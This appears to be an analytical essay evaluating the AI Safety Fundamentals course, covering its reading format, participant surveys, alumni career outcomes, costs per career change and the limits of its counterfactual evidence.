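The adapted course had eight two-hour meetings. Everyone read a text in silence, then the group discussed it before moving on to the next. The organisers chose shorter texts, which usually took no more than 20 minutes to read, and dropped the projects, governance and some technical topics. They recommended printing the readings. Slower readers took about one and a half times as long as faster ones, who could look at printed copies of the optional readings while they waited. Facilitators had to keep each discussion from running over and taking time from the next text.

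The organisers preferred reading during the meeting to take-home reading for several reasons. Participants seemed to understand the texts better, perhaps because they no longer rushed through them just before the meeting, or because they could ask about anything confusing straight away. Discussions went better with the text fresh in everyone's mind. People also seemed more energetic when they switched between reading and talking than in long discussions.

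Participants at Harvard rated the programme 8.6 out of 10. Their average score for how far they were considering a career in AI safety rose from 4.7 at the start to 7.4 at the end. But only about 45% of people answered the first survey and 65% the second, and around 40% dropped out. The organisers acknowledged that part of the increase was probably due to who had stayed.

That effect could be large. Suppose six of ten participants start with an interest rating of 6.5 and the other four with 2, for an average of 4.7. If those four leave and nobody else changes their mind, the average rises to 6.5. For departures alone to raise it to 7.4, the four who left would have had to start with an average below 1, which is unlikely. So the course may well have made some people more interested, but the figures aren't enough to work out by how much.

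The two formats also can't be compared cleanly, because the organisers thought that smooth logistics, good facilitators and selective admissions had helped too, and the readings were different. Removing the homework clearly didn't solve the attendance problem, since 40% of people left. The clearest advantage of the format without homework is that the facilitator knows everyone has had time to read the text, which EA Cambridge's organisers couldn't know. It also takes two hours a week, less than half of what participants in summer 2021 reported spending.

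The Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) listed the in-meeting version as an option in its guidance for other groups on running the course. The Harvard and MIT organisers had only tried that version in person and didn't know whether it would work online. According to MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the MIT group still runs an eight-week reading group with no work outside the meetings, and it also offered the course online in summer 2026.

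## What participants reported and where they went

After the summer 2021 round, Erwan sent participants a feedback form, and 83 of the 168 (49%) had filled it in by mid-November. About 120 people had attended at least three quarters of the discussions, so at least 37 or so of them didn't respond, and people who had drifted away had even less reason to. The answers probably give a better picture of those who got a lot out of the course than of everyone who started it.

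Bernardi later put the course's completion rate at close to 80%, compared with around 20% for massive open online courses. He didn't say which rounds he meant or what counted as completing, so the attendance figure (71%) is a better guide to 2021. The comparison also slightly favours AGISF, because its participants had to apply, while anyone can enrol in an open course.

The median respondent was 24, the youngest 16 and the oldest 41. Men made up 82% and women 18%, about the same split as among US computer science graduates. Cambridge's computer science intake was slightly more balanced (76% men), as was the effective altruism movement in its 2019 survey (71% men). Of the respondents, 70% were white, 11% East Asian, 8% of mixed ethnicity, 4% South Asian, 1% Black and 7% from other groups. These questions were optional, and Erwan added them to the next application form to get better data.

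Many 24-year-olds are about to choose a first job or a PhD, so a lot of them would have been doing something new two years later even without a course.

### Interest in an AI safety career

On the form, participants put their likelihood of pursuing a career in AI safety at 68.0% on average, and said it had been 57.5% before the course. That is an increase of 10.5 percentage points, or 18% of the starting figure, though Erwan called it a 10% increase.

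Erwan asked both questions at the end of the course. Asking the first on the application form would have given applicants a reason to exaggerate their interest. Someone who wrote 80% to get in and gave an honest 70% at the end would seem to have lost interest, even if the course had raised it. Asking both at the end also means that people answer them with the same idea of what an AI safety career involves, which some of them may not have had when they applied.

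The "before" figure may be inaccurate because it depends on memory. People who have just spent more than 30 hours on a course may like to think that it changed them, and so remember their earlier interest as weaker than it was, which would make the increase look too large. Others may assume that they always thought what they think now, which would make it look too small. The averages can't show which effect was stronger, but the first seems the greater concern because participants were reporting to the people who had just taught them for free.

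Non-response could distort this result more than faulty memory. If the 85 people who didn't answer had not changed their minds, the average increase across the whole round would be about 5 points. Their interest would have had to fall by about 10 points to bring the average change to zero, which seems unlikely for people who mostly stopped turning up or ignored a form. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Based on the spread of answers Erwan published, the standard error of the increase would be under 4 points even if each person's two answers were unrelated.

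An average also hides the participants who turned away from AI safety careers. One had been considering AI safety more or less seriously for five years and finished the course more certain that it wasn't the right career, though they still planned to follow the field for fun. That response lowers the course's average, but settling the question after five years is a good result for the participant and probably for the field.

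Erwan didn't want every participant to go into AI safety. There were few jobs at the time, and Erwan thought many participants might do more good working on other problems. The next round was to make this clearer, and to present machine-learning experience as a good first step for those who couldn't yet get a safety job.

The 15 facilitators who answered the facilitator survey thought that, on average, 1.5 people in their group were at least 80% likely to pursue a career in AI safety. If the other facilitators would have answered similarly, that makes about 50 people across the 33 groups, or just under 30% of participants. This is more cautious than the participants' own estimates, which averaged 68%, though an average likelihood doesn't measure quite the same thing as the share of people who are at least 80% likely.

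### Views on risk, and the value of the time

Participants also said how their view of the risks from future AI systems had changed:

- 42% were more concerned
- 49% had not changed their view
- 5% were less concerned
- 4% were unsure

Participants who became more concerned said they now understood more of the ways AI could go wrong, saw few concrete paths to safety, or had realised how few people were working on the problem. Those who became less concerned generally felt they understood the situation better and had noticed how much researchers disagree. Far more participants became more concerned than less, which isn't surprising given that the course mainly set out the arguments for concern.

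Respondents rated the novelty of the readings 6.9 out of 10 on average, so most of the material was new to them, though many had already read something about AI safety. Nobody tested what they learned. Erwan considered adding a survey of how well participants understood the main concepts, but for 2021 there are only their own impressions.

According to Erwan, respondents overwhelmingly said that the course was two to ten times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time. Erwan didn't publish the individual answers, and warned that the respondents might not represent everyone. The comparison also depends on the alternative. One person would probably have had "a bit of extra downtime" in the short term, and something twice as valuable as that might not be very valuable.

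Bernardi's August 2022 job advert gave a different version, in which participants thought the course was at least twice as *time-efficient* for learning about AI safety and getting involved. That is a harder comparison, and some of the comments support it. One participant said they would otherwise have spent another year or two reading technical papers now and then, without knowing which to prioritise. The participant who expected more downtime thought they would still have read most of the texts, but months or years later.

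Participants made similar comments about careers. One had intended to leave their job around January 2022 to spend more time on AI safety, and found that a fixed weekly slot for thinking about it made leaving much easier to plan. Another hoped to write a master's thesis in the field, and thought they probably couldn't have made AI safety part of their studies without the course. Others planned to apply for PhDs, internships or research grants, or to steer their existing research towards safety. They wanted introductions to mentors, advice on choosing between a PhD and a job at an AI company, and more concrete project ideas. Erwan picked these comments by hand to show a range of views, so they aren't evidence of how common each view was.

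### The first reported jobs

Bernardi's advert listed some of what alumni had gone on to do by August 2022:

- machine-learning engineering at leading software or AI companies
- a technical post at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation
- independent research
- further training through SERI MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, and MLAB, a machine-learning bootcamp
- an offer of a research fellowship at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation
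- two offers from Open Philanthropy's team for growing the longtermist movement, one of which led to a hire

The last two came through a database of participants who had agreed to let the organisers share their details. Bernardi described the Open Philanthropy offers as counterfactual, meaning they wouldn't have happened without the database. These offers are the most convincing items on the list because they can be traced to the course. The engineering jobs are the least convincing, since Bernardi didn't say they involved safety. He called the cases anecdotal and thought there were probably others the team hadn't tracked.

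Some alumni also contributed in ways that a list of jobs would not show. In *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, a 2021 participant with thousands of hours of machine-learning training describes returning as a facilitator to keep up with the research and meet potential colleagues. They also thought that engineers who make AI more capable should know about safety, and expected some of the group to end up in such jobs.

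### The 2024 follow-up

The most ambitious attempt to find out what happened to participants covers the 2022 alignment track. BlueDot Impact first used the application forms to judge who was already working on AI safety when the organisers accepted them. Two years later the team looked up each person online, checking LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety. It also sent alumni a survey in January 2024. These were the results for the 342 people with offers:

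| Situation | People |
|---|---|
| Already working on AI safety when accepted | 18 |
| Started since, and had wanted to when they applied | 85 |
| Started since, and had not planned to when they applied | 20 |
| Not found to be working on it roughly full-time | 219 |

That makes 123 people working on AI safety roughly full-time, 105 more than at the start. Of those 105, 85 had begun with tentative plans to enter the field but weren't yet contributing to it, and the other 20 either had another career in mind or hadn't done any career planning. BlueDot Impact compared these people's plans from January 2022 with their later actions and survey answers, and concluded that most of the 20 would not be in the field without the course.

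The 20 are fairly persuasive evidence that the course changed people's minds. Applicants to a course on AI alignment have every reason to claim that they want to work on it, so those who said otherwise were probably telling the truth. But they were already interested enough to apply for a course that takes several hours a week, and developments in AI over the next two years might have changed their minds without it.

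### Problems with the count

The published figures contain some small errors. In the headline, 37% of participants now work on AI safety, but 123 out of 342 is 36%. A base of about 332 would give 37%, so perhaps a few people turned down their offers. The 123 is the sum of 18, 85 and 20, which assumes that all 18 participants already in the field stayed there. More importantly, "most of the 20" in the main text, which could mean as few as 11, becomes all 20 in the conclusion.

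BlueDot Impact calls the 123 people graduates, but the number includes everyone who received an offer. There are no reliable attendance records for 2022, so some of the 123 may have come once or not at all. Counting everyone with an offer avoids judging the course only by the people who liked it enough to finish, but measuring the course's effect this way requires a similar group without offers for comparison.

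The tracing would miss people whose work leaves no public record, and might include some whose "AI safety-motivated" work is hard to distinguish from ordinary machine learning. The organisers made these judgements about their own course and didn't report how many alumni answered the survey.

Readers on the forum LessWrong objected to how BlueDot presented the results. BlueDot's post there, *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024), at first had a title about the share of participants "having an impact". One reader replied that the figures only counted people who described themselves as working on AI safety, and that people can have an impact in many other jobs. The reader liked the course overall, but found the post too much like marketing to trust. BlueDot changed the title to refer to people "working on AI safety", which is much closer to what the team had measured.

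The field also grew. One set of estimates puts the number of people working full-time on AI safety at about 400 in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Some of the increase is because the later estimate included more organisations, but there were clearly many more jobs for alumni to move into. On these figures, the 105 new people equal 15% of the field's growth over three years, which is a lot for one round of one course. The course may have brought many people into the field, or by 2022 most people already heading for the field may have been taking it.

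BlueDot Impact doesn't seem to have published any later follow-up of the 2021 or 2022 participants. It now says on its website that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months, but it gives this figure for its courses in general, without defining "impactful roles" or explaining how it calculated the figure.

### The cost of a career change

If the £440 per student that BlueDot Impact reported applies to all 342 people with offers, the total of about £150,000 works out as follows:

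| Result | People | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Additional people in the field | 105 | £1,400 |
| People credited to the course | 20 | £7,500 |
| The same, if "most" means 11 | 11 | £13,700 |

Even the highest of these is small compared with a year's salary for a researcher, but the figures leave out a lot. BlueDot doesn't say what the £440 covers. Facilitators' pay alone, at £800 for a group of five or six, would come to £133–160 per participant, which leaves about £300 for staff and other costs. The total also excludes the participants' own time. Many alumni went on to mentoring programmes, bootcamps or grants that cost much more per person, and crediting the course with the whole career change ignores that spending.

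The course's value for the 85 who already wanted to work in the field is harder to estimate. The organisers say the course helped them find good roles sooner and do better work in them, but neither BlueDot Impact nor anyone else has published how much sooner. If it was three months on average, the course added about 21 years of work, at a cost of roughly £7,000 per added year. If it was two weeks, it added a little over three years, at about £46,000 each. So the value of speeding people up could easily be larger than that of the 20 conversions, or quite small.

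### Would they have got there anyway?

Bernardi doubts that anyone can find out what participants would have done without the course. He wrote in 2024 that people take a course because they are already interested in its subject, so "you'll never know the counterfactual". He based his confidence in the course on what he saw and heard. For instance, people regularly told the team that it had raised the level of conversation in job interviews at leading alignment organisations.

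He is right about individuals, but the effect on a group can be estimated by looking at similar people who didn't take the course. BlueDot had a list of 108 applicants whom the organisers turned away in 2022, with the same information about their backgrounds and plans as for everyone else. Of the 324 people with offers who weren't yet in the field, 105 (32%) later joined it. If a fifth of the 108 also joined, then at that rate about 65 of the 324 would have joined without the course, and the course would account for about 40 of the 105.

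Nobody has reported the real figure for the 108, but it is very unlikely to be zero. Jones looked up some of the rejected applicants from March 2024 on LinkedIn, and their profiles suggested that they were seriously trying to get into AI safety or had already done so.

Simply comparing participants with rejected applicants would still make the course look more effective than it was, since the organisers tried to reject the weaker applicants. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no stake in the programmes, suggests comparing the applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it. These two groups should be almost equally able, so a large difference in their later careers would probably be due to the programme. Evaluators could do most of this work using application scores and public profiles. Thomas-Walters checked 17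 AI safety programmes, including BlueDot, and found none that had published a comparison with rejected applicants.

This method needs more people near the cut-off than a single round provides, so Thomas-Walters recommends combining data from several programmes. One commenter who selects people for similar programmes objected that the top three participants often matter more than the other 12 put together, and are never near the cut-off. When another commenter made a similar point, Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. That seems right about whether they would enter the field, but getting them there a year earlier could still be a large benefit. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS (formerly SERI MATS), defended his programme in much the same way, saying that its main aim is to speed people up.

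Thomas-Walters also asks whether alumni took jobs that someone equally good would otherwise have filled, in which case the field hasn't gained a person. BlueDot's follow-up doesn't address this question, and answering it would mean asking employers about their other candidates.

The best outside evidence comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a 2026 post by one of its grantmakers, includes a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on AI safety and other catastrophic risks. Respondents named the four most important influences on their careers without a list to choose from. Five (2%) named the online AGISF course, while 82 named a university group and 66 named the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

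The survey mainly reflects influences from 2020 to 2022, when the course was new. Coefficient Giving found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do this kind of work, and respondents may have been inclined to mention projects it funded. People listing four influences are also more likely to name whatever first got them interested, and most came to AGISF after that. Five people named AGISF and six named SERI MATS, which isn't a bad result for a course that takes a few hours a week. But it is consistent with AGISF mostly helping people who were already moving towards this kind of work.

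The same post has accounts from two people who took the course early. Kidd completed it before joining the SERI MATS pilot, and Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, was in the AGISF pilot. Neither names the course as an influence on his career, though Kidd lists seven influences and Nanda describes his in some detail, from a Harry Potter fan novel to a job offer from Anthropic.
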